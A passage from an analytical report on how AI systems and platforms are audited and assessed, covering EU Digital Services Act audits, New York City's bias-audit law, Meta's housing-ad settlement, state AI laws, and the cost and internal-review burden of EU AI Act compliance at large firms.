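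*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) proposes going further by also allowing independent researchers, journalists and civil society groups to examine platforms and AI systems. It warns of "audit washing", in which an auditor serves its client's interests, and classifies paid auditors as second parties because they have a contract with the platform. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, payment alone does not make an assessor a second party, but the proposal does not depend on that classification.

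The Digital Services Act, unlike the AI Act, gives approved researchers a right to access platforms' data, which they could use to check auditors' conclusions as well as platforms' claims. Detailed rules for this access took effect only on 29 October 2025, after the period the second audits covered.

### AI features and the first audit of ChatGPT

Scott and Jahangir found that, in their risk assessments, most companies treated generative AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but considered it across all kinds of harm in 2026. Google added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress reported that AI had made fake reviews harder to detect.

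Auditors can easily check some of the new figures but learn little from them. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. An auditor could confirm both numbers from TikTok's records, but Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear what share of TikTok's AI-generated content the labelled videos make up. To find out, an auditor could have specialists identify the AI-generated videos in a random sample of 10,000. If they found 1,500, of which 900 had labels, TikTok would be failing to label about 40% of its AI-generated videos. The specialists would make mistakes, but the auditor would learn far more from the result than from the total.

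The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent. In its risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere. If X's auditor again withholds conclusions on duties under investigation, the audit will not show whether X properly assessed the risk from its own chatbot.

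A platform must assess its risks every year, and also before it launches any feature, including an AI feature, that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this extra assessment. According to Albert, they avoided saying whether a particular launch should have had one, because that would have required deciding what counts as critical. The AI Act's rule on substantial modifications has a similar weakness. Under either rule, an outsider who checks only that a firm has a policy will not learn whether the firm decided correctly.

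ChatGPT will be the first general AI assistant to undergo one of these audits. Under the Commission's rules, the first audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies a firm that it has designated the firm's service. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, according to Peers, so the period should start in December 2026. The auditor must finish within a year of the period's start, and OpenAI could then wait until about March 2028 to publish the report.

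OpenAI may replace the model behind ChatGPT several times during that year. The rules require an auditor's samples to represent the whole period and take account of relevant changes to the service. A test of the version available in November 2027 would not be enough to show how ChatGPT answered a suicidal teenager in January. The auditor will need to test during the year, or OpenAI will have to preserve the earlier versions with their instructions and safety filters.

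## Bias audits and court-ordered checks in the United States

In two American cases, outsiders had to measure an AI system's behaviour with a formula that the authorities had set or agreed to, whereas auditors under the Digital Services Act often have to use benchmarks that the platform chose. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools. A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department required Meta to show housing advertisements more evenly to different groups, and an outside reviewer checked the figures.

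### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These duties fall on the employer, although vendors usually build the tools.

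The auditor first calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 28 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is:

0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The combinations can show problems that don't appear in the totals. In a worked example in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98, but Native American women have 0.79. That group has only 17 applicants, and selecting one more would raise its ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unstable figures but often leaves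 the smallest groups without a result.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can be misleading when employers interview only the few highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 5 women and 15 men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

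Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ for employers, confirms that the law does not require them to act on a poor result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. But other laws still prohibit discrimination, so the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue.

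### Pooled, missing and invented data

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. The table shows how this can hide a poor ratio at one of them.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 28 of 100 (28%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 428 of 1,100 (38.9%) | 440 of 1,100 (40%) | 0.97 |

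An employer may publish a figure pooled from several employers' data if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The employers may have been hiring for different kinds of jobs.

Pooling employers' data can also produce a low ratio when no single employer has one. Suppose one employer selects 50% of its 100 female applicants and 50% of its 400 male applicants, while another selects 10% of its 400 female applicants and 10% of its 100 male applicants. Each employer selects women and men at the same rate, but the pooled rates are 18% for women and 42% for men, a ratio of 0.43.

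Allowing employers to pool data is reasonable because many have too few applicants to calculate a reliable ratio from their own data. But the city could have required each employer to publish its own figures next to the pooled ones. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits from 44 published reports and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report.

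Missing data was an even bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Suppose a tool selects 38 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.95, and also assesses 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 38 of 150, or 25%, and the ratio would fall to 0.63. Using this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. Under the more plausible assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

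If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city set no requirements. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits can't show how the tool treats applicants. Auditors also applied the impact ratio inconsistently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate.

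Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city also let auditors or standards bodies decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. A fixed formula therefore did not make the audits comparable.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined compliance in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Many of the employers had previously hired Cornell graduates, so the results are more informative about professional jobs than about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

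An employer needs an audit only if it uses a covered tool, so the study does not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider cannot tell which of them needs an audit.

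An employer without a visible audit may not have used such a tool, may have decided that its tool was not covered, may have posted an audit that the students did not find, or may have commissioned one and illegally withheld it. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish an audit would be 100% if only the 18 employers with reports used covered tools, but 9% if 200 employers did. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

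The published results may also be unusually good, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8. In the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure is not directly comparable with the share of low ratios in the first study, because it counts an audit with 20 ratios even if only one of them is low.

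### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how New York City had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, reviewed procedures and made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer alleged to have broken the law.

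The Comptroller's staff also re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, but the staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published something, so the comparison shows that the department checked poorly, but not how many other employers broke the law.

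The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because the department relied mainly on complaints and most test complaints were misdirected. The second is more persuasive. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department's head told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this.

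The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, monitor yearly audits and ask for demonstrations of tools, but it declined to look systematically for unreported violations or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, which would benefit their firm, DCI Consulting, because it sells bias audits.

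### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's algorithms decide which people in a landlord's intended audience see a housing advertisement. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that these algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. The parties settled within days. According to the Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the act. It also dropped a tool for finding audiences and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

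This system compares the people seeing an advertisement with the *eligible audience* (everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and could have seen it). It then adjusts delivery to bring the two closer together. The *variance* is the share of impressions (showings of the advertisement) that would have to move from one demographic group to another to match the makeup of the eligible audience. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 42% of the impressions, the variance is 8%.

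Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for *coverage*, the share of housing advertisements with a variance of at most 10% or 5%. The table compares these targets with the results for May to August 2024 in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report by Guidehouse, the outside reviewer.

| Group and variance limit | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
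|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race or ethnicity, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every check in the five published reports, sometimes narrowly. For September to December 2023, Guidehouse reported 58.8% against the target of 56.8%. Even in May to August 2024, 36% of advertisements with at least 300 impressions exceeded the stricter limit for race.

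### What the reviewer could verify

Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, and the Justice Department consented. Retail Dive reported that the court had the final say in any dispute. Meta gave Guidehouse totals for each advertisement, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage and got exactly the same coverage as Meta. This shows that Meta's final arithmetic was right, but not that the totals were, because both calculations started from them.

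Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it created artificial data to test the earlier steps, such as how Meta sampled the eligible audience and estimated race. Meta does not store users' race, so it estimates the probability that a user belongs to a group from their surname and neighbourhood, and counts them in the group if that probability passes a 50% threshold. It also adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the threshold, but accepted it because it was common practice.

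Some samples of the eligible audience were also smaller than Meta had requested. Guidehouse examined advertisements with a daily sample of 385 people or fewer. At 385 people, the margin of error is about five percentage points, the same as the stricter variance limit. Guidehouse calculated how much these samples could have inflated coverage and found that Meta would still have met its targets.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn that draws on work by university researchers, makes a more basic criticism. Meta could meet the targets without helping the people the settlement was meant to help:

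- **Fewer impressions for everyone.** If an advertisement gets 60,000 impressions among men and 40,000 among equally numerous eligible women, Meta could cut the men's figure to 40,000. The variance would fall from 10% to zero, but no additional woman would see the advertisement.
- **Repeated impressions.** Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal delivery.
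- **Small advertisements.** Each advertisement counts equally towards coverage. If 85 advertisements with 2,000 impressions each met the 10% limit and 15 with a million each did not, coverage would be 85%, above the target for race. Yet only about 1% of all impressions would come from advertisements within the limit.

These examples show what the targets allow, but Ebadolahi does not show that Meta exploited them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it did, because Meta does not publish enough data for an independent audit. Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit advertisements, but Guidehouse's published checks cover only housing.

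The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023 and said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The department's case page was last updated in January 2025 and lists no report after the fifth, which Guidehouse revised in December 2024. It does not mention an extension or early end to the oversight. The page therefore does not show whether Meta met the targets from September 2024 to June 2026, the last 22 months of the planned term, or whether it kept the system afterwards.

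### The two checks compared

| | Local Law 144 | Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Ratio between groups' selection or scoring rates | Difference between the eligible audience and the people shown the advertisement |
| Threshold | None | Eight negotiated coverage targets |
| Data access | Largely left to the auditor, employer and vendor | Meta's totals for each advertisement, plus artificial data |
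| Publicity | A summary on each employer's website, with no central register | Full reports on the Justice Department's website |
| Sanction | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for missing audits or notices, but nothing for a poor ratio | Enforcement by the court |

The settlement was a stronger check than New York's law, mainly because Meta could fail it. The same reviewer applied the same targets every four months, so readers can follow the results over time. New York's law applied to many more organisations, but an employer could avoid an audit by deciding that its tool was not covered.

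The four-fifths rule and Meta's measure can lead to different verdicts on the same tool. The hiring tool that selected 28 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men fails the four-fifths rule but stays within Meta's 10% limit. Women were half of the applicants but only 41% of those selected, so the variance is about 9%. With two groups of equal size, the 5% limit is close to the four-fifths rule, since it corresponds to a ratio of selection rates of 0.82.

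The variance measure is much weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the eligible audience and sees none of the impressions, the variance is only 5%, even though the group's impact ratio is zero. A regulator that wants to protect small minorities would need to set a limit for each group as well as for the total.

### What the states require in late 2026

Colorado, California, Illinois and New York do not appear to have a general requirement that private companies hire an outside auditor for AI used in decisions such as hiring or lending, though New York City's law remains an exception. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on developers of the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but those laws deal with safety frameworks and incident reports.

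Colorado came closest to a broad duty to assess applications. Its 2024 AI Act would have required impact assessments, risk-management programmes and reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, and Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the new law contains none of these three duties. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must also explain the tool's role and how to correct wrong data.

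Colorado's start date is not certain. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended. The detailed rules were still a draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

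California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that businesses must notify people before using an automated decision tool and generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. California's privacy regulations separately require businesses to carry out their own risk assessments for these uses. They have until the end of 2027 to assess tools already in use.

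California may also give employers an indirect reason to test for bias. An employer does not have to offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer would find it hard to rely on this exception without measuring how the tool's results differ between groups.

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and they prohibit its discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer can be liable for a biased tool even though the amendments do not require a yearly audit. New York State's LOADinG Act covers the government's own AI systems, according to a guide by the compliance company GLACIS (2026), so it does not extend New York City's audit requirement to private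 employers elsewhere in the state.

These differences in scope affect whether the CV-ranking software from the earlier examples is covered. Suppose a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications and considers other information before choosing among them. Colorado's law would probably cover the tool, because the ranking affects who gets an interview. California's rules would probably cover its use on at least the applicants whose applications nobody reads, because no human is involved in rejecting them. In New York City, the employer would have to decide whether the ranking counts for more than any other criterion. If the employer decided that it did not, it would not publish an audit.

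## What assessment demands of a firm with hundreds of systems

A lawyer can probably work out which rules cover one CV-ranking tool in a few days, but a large technology firm has to do the same for everything it builds, buys and changes. Microsoft staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for internal review in the year to June 2026, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The AI Act has no special procedure for firms of this size. Before they can assess anything, they must find their systems, decide where one system ends and the next begins, classify each one, establish their own role and collect evidence from suppliers.

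### Finding the systems

The Act doesn't expressly require a firm to list all its AI systems, but a firm can't classify a system it doesn't know about. The products it sells are easy to find, but it is harder to notice when a vendor adds a ranking feature to office software in a routine update, or when a team connects a language model to a spreadsheet of job applicants. Tools such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio let people build AI agents with little programming, so a recruiter could build a CV-sorting agent in an afternoon without telling the legal department.

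No single record would show all of these. The purchasing department knows about the office software but not the new feature, and has no reason to know about the agent. A firm therefore has to check contracts, software logs and cloud bills, ask staff what they use, and repeat the search regularly.

Microsoft keeps inventories of its models and services. Under its revised internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, teams that deploy another company's AI application also record its intended uses, operating context and known limitations in an "AI asset registry". For the AI Act, each entry would also need the firm's legal role, the system's class and the reason for it, and the version the firm last assessed. Each entry should also name the suppliers and versions of the main components, so that the firm knows which products to check when a component fails.

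### Deciding what counts as one system

Suppose a recruitment product has one part that extracts facts from CVs, another that ranks the applicants, and a third that writes an explanation for the recruiter. The vendor sells the product in separate editions for office, warehouse and hospital jobs. The vendor could count the whole product as one system, count three systems by part or by edition, or count each part of each edition separately, which makes nine.

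Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the vendor could not treat the extraction software as a separate, harmless system, because the three parts together influence a decision about an applicant. Whether each edition needs its own technical file is a matter of judgement. One file with a chapter on each edition seems defensible if the editions share a model, a purpose and a risk analysis, but a separate file for the hospital edition is safer if it uses different training data and also judges medical qualifications.

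Merging the files saves paperwork but adds work to each change. If each of the three editions undergoes four substantial modifications a year, the vendor faces twelve reassessments either way, but with a single file it must also show each time that the change did not affect the other two editions. If a single certificate covered all three, its suspension would affect them all at once.

For devices in some of the middle risk classes, EU medical-device law lets notified bodies examine the files of representative devices from a group instead of every file. Annex VII of the AI Act has no such rule, so the notified body examines each system's file. A provider of 40 similar biometric systems would need 40 examinations, although the later ones should take less work.

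### Classifying them

The best-known attempt to classify a company's typical AI systems is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies use AI, tried to classify 106 enterprise systems under the draft EU AI Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not. It could not classify the other 40%, mostly because the draft was unclear about critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

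The sample was not random, and lawmakers have since added the exemption for minor tasks and narrowed the definition of a safety component. Still, the study gives an idea of how much depends on the unclear cases. If a firm with 400 systems had the same mix, 72 would be high-risk and 160 would be unclear, so the total number of high-risk systems could be anywhere from 72 to 232.

More recent evidence comes from consultations, which do not measure how often firms disagree about a system's class. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that stakeholders repeatedly asked for clarity on how to apply the EU's digital rules, more than for changes to them. The EU also conceded, in a recital to the omnibus, that the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified.

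A large firm has some reason to treat a system as high-risk when its classification is in doubt. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €6 billion for a firm with a turnover of €200 billion. Actual fines may be far lower, but even a 1% chance of a €10 million fine has an expected cost of €100,000, more than most official estimates of the cost of assessing one system. The firm may prefer the cheaper option of changing the product or its instructions so that the product clearly has no listed use.

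### Provider, deployer or both

One firm can have different roles for the same kind of software.

| What the firm does with a CV-ranking tool | Its role |
|---|---|
| Sells its own tool to employers | Provider |
| Uses its own tool to hire staff | Provider and deployer |
| Uses another vendor's tool to hire staff | Deployer |
| Sells another vendor's tool under its own brand | Provider |
| Builds a tool to order, which a customer puts into service under the customer's name | Usually supplier, with the customer as provider |

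A firm's duties for each system depend on whether it is the provider or the deployer. The provider carries out the conformity assessment. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Before using a high-risk system on workers, an employer must also tell them and their representatives.

A firm's internal categories do not always match these legal roles. Microsoft's standard now has a Developer Chapter and a Deployer Chapter, but the Deployer Chapter covers only applications from other companies. When Microsoft's own human resources department uses Copilot, the Developer Chapter applies. Under the AI Act, a firm that used its own high-risk tool this way would have both a provider's and a deployer's duties, so its lawyers would need to check that the Developer Chapter covered both.

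When a firm builds a system to order, it is often unclear who counts as the provider. Microsoft's reviewers handled more than 450 "Sensitive Use" cases in the year to June 2026, and nearly 30% of them, about 130, were custom solutions for customers. About a fifth of the custom cases were in healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were in financial services. If such a system is high-risk, the contract should specify whose name it will carry and who will assess it, because a hospital that commissions software may not expect to become its provider.

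### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an employer that adapts a general assistant to rank applicants becomes a provider. So does a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one already on the market.

The amended article, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, then relieves the assistant's original provider of its role for that specific system but requires it to help. Where relevant, it must make three things available to the employer:

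- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted access for testing and validation

The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A general recommendation is probably not clear enough. In its filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft defines "unsupported uses" as foreseeable uses that it did not design or evaluate a system for, or that it recommends customers avoid. An employer could argue that advising against a use is different from saying that the system is not for high-risk purposes.

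Software can support the exclusion. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, refuses requests to evaluate individual employees' performance, and such evaluation would be a listed use in many cases. A refusal like this is better evidence of the intended purpose than a sentence in the terms of service, although a customer may find ways around it.

The clause is reasonable for the maker of a translation tool, who can't prepare evidence for every use that customers invent, but less so for a firm that earns money from the broadest possible use of its assistant. Such a firm loses little by the exclusion, while the employer is left without evidence it needs, such as the origin of the training data. An effective exclusion may leave customers with no lawful way to use the assistant for recruitment, but this protects applicants only if customers obey the exclusion.

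The exclusion may also be narrower than it looks, because it applies only to the second paragraph of Article 25. An employer could argue that the duty in the fourth paragraph to sign a written agreement still applies. The supplier would reply that it never agreed to supply anything for a high-risk system, and the paragraph doesn't clearly require it to sign. Separate rules do require developers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on them some documentation of the models' capabilities and limits.

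Microsoft tells its customers that they must match their use of AI to the laws that apply to them, including the EU AI Act, even when they use ready-made online software. This is sensible, since Microsoft can't see everything a customer uses Copilot for. But customers without AI specialists must notice for themselves when a new use has made them a provider under the Act.

### Collecting evidence from suppliers

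A large firm depends on suppliers too. If it has 60 high-risk systems with five outside components each, it has to document 300 uses of components. If the same 20 suppliers provide them all, 20 framework agreements may be enough, with an annex for each product. Each agreement should require the supplier to share test results and give notice of new versions, though suppliers can still protect their trade secrets.

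Large firms have more bargaining power with their suppliers than small ones do. Microsoft or Google can refuse to buy a component until the supplier provides its test results, while a small recruitment vendor usually has to accept a model developer's standard terms.

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that contracts now often contain warranties that a product complies with AI rules. A warranty may let the buyer recover money if the product does not comply, but it gives an assessor no evidence of compliance to examine.

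Anyone who publishes components under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the duty to sign an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The developer of a freely downloadable language model therefore has this duty, but may not know who has downloaded the model, and the law doesn't specify how the two sides are to find each other.

Standard forms of evidence would help everyone in the AI supply chain. Microsoft is a founding member of the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched to write common conformity specifications for AI suppliers and their customers.

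### What it costs

A simple model separates what a firm pays once from what it pays for every system. In the first year, the total cost *C* is:

*C* = *F* + *N* × (*D* + *A* + *r* × *A*)

Here *F* is the cost of the quality management system and *N* is the number of high-risk systems. For each system, *D* is the cost of meeting and documenting the requirements, *A* is the cost of one assessment, and *r* is the number of reassessments in the year.

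The most detailed official estimates date from 2021, when the think tank CEPS and two consultancies studied the planned law for the Commission. The table combines figures from the study, DataGuidance's summary of it, and CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Setting up a new quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000 |
| Maintaining it | €71,400 a year |
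| Meeting the requirements for an average AI product | About €30,000 a year |
| One outside assessment | €16,800 to €23,000 |

The €30,000 is roughly 17% of the investment in an average product, so that product cost about €176,000. Large firms' products often cost far more. Microsoft had more than 250 clinicians help evaluate Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions. If each had worked one day at €600, this step alone would have cost €150,000.

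The Commission's own 2021 impact assessment gave lower estimates. Meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The assessment left out the cost of a quality management system because, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said most companies making AI systems already had one. That is plausible for a medical device maker but much less so for a young software company.

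Critics, on the other hand, overstated the cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated in 2021 that the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied that the critics had apparently applied the 17% to all investment in AI. The main costs fall only on high-risk systems, which the study put at 10% of AI systems and the Commission at 5% to 15%. Even for those, the full 17% applies only to a firm that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. Both points are convincing, but the 10% was an assumption. If the share of high-risk systems were closer to appliedAI's range of 18% to 58%, the total cost would be several times the study's estimate.

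The press reported a newer range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system in October 2026. Mills attributes it to the European Commission but names no document, so its origin is unconfirmed. Mills adds that the range covers only systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules and that other systems would cost more, but does not say whether the cost is yearly or one-off. The range is close to the 2021 figure of €30,000, so it may be a reworking of the old study. A firm should not base a budget on the newer range.

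Industry figures are higher. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put yearly operating costs at €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The association represents companies that would have to pay these costs, but its members may also have a more accurate idea of what consultants and engineers charge than a 2021 forecast can give.

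The Commission estimated what the omnibus would save, but not the costs that would remain. It expected its 2025 proposal to save €297 million to €433 million in total. Eunews (2025) put the savings from simpler requirements for small and mid-sized firms, including simplified technical documentation, at €225 million or more a year. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, called the estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". They are also partly out of date, because lawmakers kept some duties that the Commission had wanted to drop, such as registering systems that use the exemption for minor tasks.

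### Why size helps, and what updates do to the advantage

At the midpoints of the study's ranges, the quality management system costs about €333,000 in the first year, including maintenance. Each high-risk system costs about €50,000, of which €20,000 is for an outside assessment. The table compares a firm with one high-risk system to a firm with 100.

| Cost per system in the first year | One system | 100 systems | Ratio |
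|---|---|---|---|
| No reassessments | €383,000 | €53,000 | 7.2 |
| Monthly reassessments at full price | €623,000 | €293,000 | 2.1 |
| Monthly reassessments at a quarter of the price | €443,000 | €113,000 | 3.9 |

The large firm saves about €330,000 per system in every row because it spreads the fixed cost over 100 systems. But monthly reassessments add €240,000 per system for both firms, which makes the saving much less important. If the small firm never changed its product and the large firm reassessed each system 17 times a year, the large firm would pay more per system.

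Few firms would need a full reassessment every month, since a good plan for future changes can keep most updates from counting as substantial modifications. The last row applies if the firm can reuse three quarters of its earlier work. Large firms are probably best at reusing work because they can afford automated tests that run on every version, so they may regain much of the advantage they lose through frequent updates.

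The model leaves out several things. A quality management system for 100 products costs more than one for a single product, and Article 17 lets small firms have a simpler one. Many large firms already have such systems, so their additional cost is lower. Most listed uses require only internal control, so *A* is often the cost of staff time rather than a notified body's fee. The model also omits delay, which may well be the largest cost for a firm that earns millions a day from a product and has to wait weeks to improve it.

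The number of high-risk systems matters more than any of these refinements. At €50,000 each, the 72 to 232 systems in the earlier example would cost €3.6 million to €11.6 million, plus the fixed cost. Either sum is trivial for Microsoft, but not for a firm with 400 systems and modest profits, such as a regional bank.

### Internal review at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's review begins with employees answering a few factual questions about a planned release. Software then directs them to the requirements for that release's level of risk. The Microsoft report describes new quality checks on this step but gives no error rate for the employees' answers. A wrong answer could mean that a high-risk product faces only the requirements for a lower level of risk.

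Microsoft sends a release to its Sensitive Uses team if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, about a quarter of them in the latest year. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Microsoft does not allow teams to deploy another company's application for uses in a restricted category.

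These criteria only partly overlap with the AI Act's categories. Copilot Cowork needed a Sensitive Use review because it acts on its own, but autonomy does not make a system high-risk under the Act. Software that ranks job applicants would probably meet both tests. Microsoft treats its programme as an early indicator of which products may be high-risk under various laws, which seems the right use for it. A completed internal review is useful evidence for an Annex VI assessment but does not replace it.

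Reviewers may also have little time for each case. Nearly 2,500 submissions a year is about ten per working day, and 450 Sensitive Use cases a year is almost two per working day. Microsoft can keep this pace because it spreads the work across product teams, trained "champions" in each division and a central office. But the number of cases doesn't show whether the reviews have an effect. The number of products that reviewers rejected, delayed or sent back for major changes would be much better evidence, but Microsoft's account of its release reviews doesn't include it.

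Its case studies are more informative, though Microsoft chose them. After tests of the image generator MAI-Image-1, the team tightened the filter for pictures of children and accepted that it would block some harmless images. For Copilot Cowork, Microsoft writes only that tests found "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, and gives no numbers or basis for comparison.

Google reviews models separately from the products it builds on them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while applications go through a common launch system, central reviews by risk experts and several specialised forums. In 2025, one of Google's testing teams completed more than 350 exercises in which staff tried to make the company's AI produce harmful results. Microsoft counts more than 100 operations by its own attack team that year, but the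 two companies may define an exercise very differently. Google does not state how many launches its forums reviewed or refused, so its description of them is even harder to judge than Microsoft's.

Outsiders can verify some of this. Both companies publish "cards" that describe a model's capabilities and limits, and researchers can compare those descriptions with the model's behaviour. Microsoft had published 20 cards for applications and platforms since January 2026. Google released a report on how it tested Gemini 3 for severe risks and named outside evaluators, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. But outsiders can't tell from these documents whether a given product went through review, what the reviewers objected to or whether the product team followed their advice.

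### Shared files and shared faults

A firm with many systems can write much of its technical documentation once. It can put the description and tests of each shared component, such as a language model, a safety filter or a logging service, in a separate module that each product's file refers to. The product team then adds what is specific to its own use, such as the purpose, the people affected and the tests in that setting.

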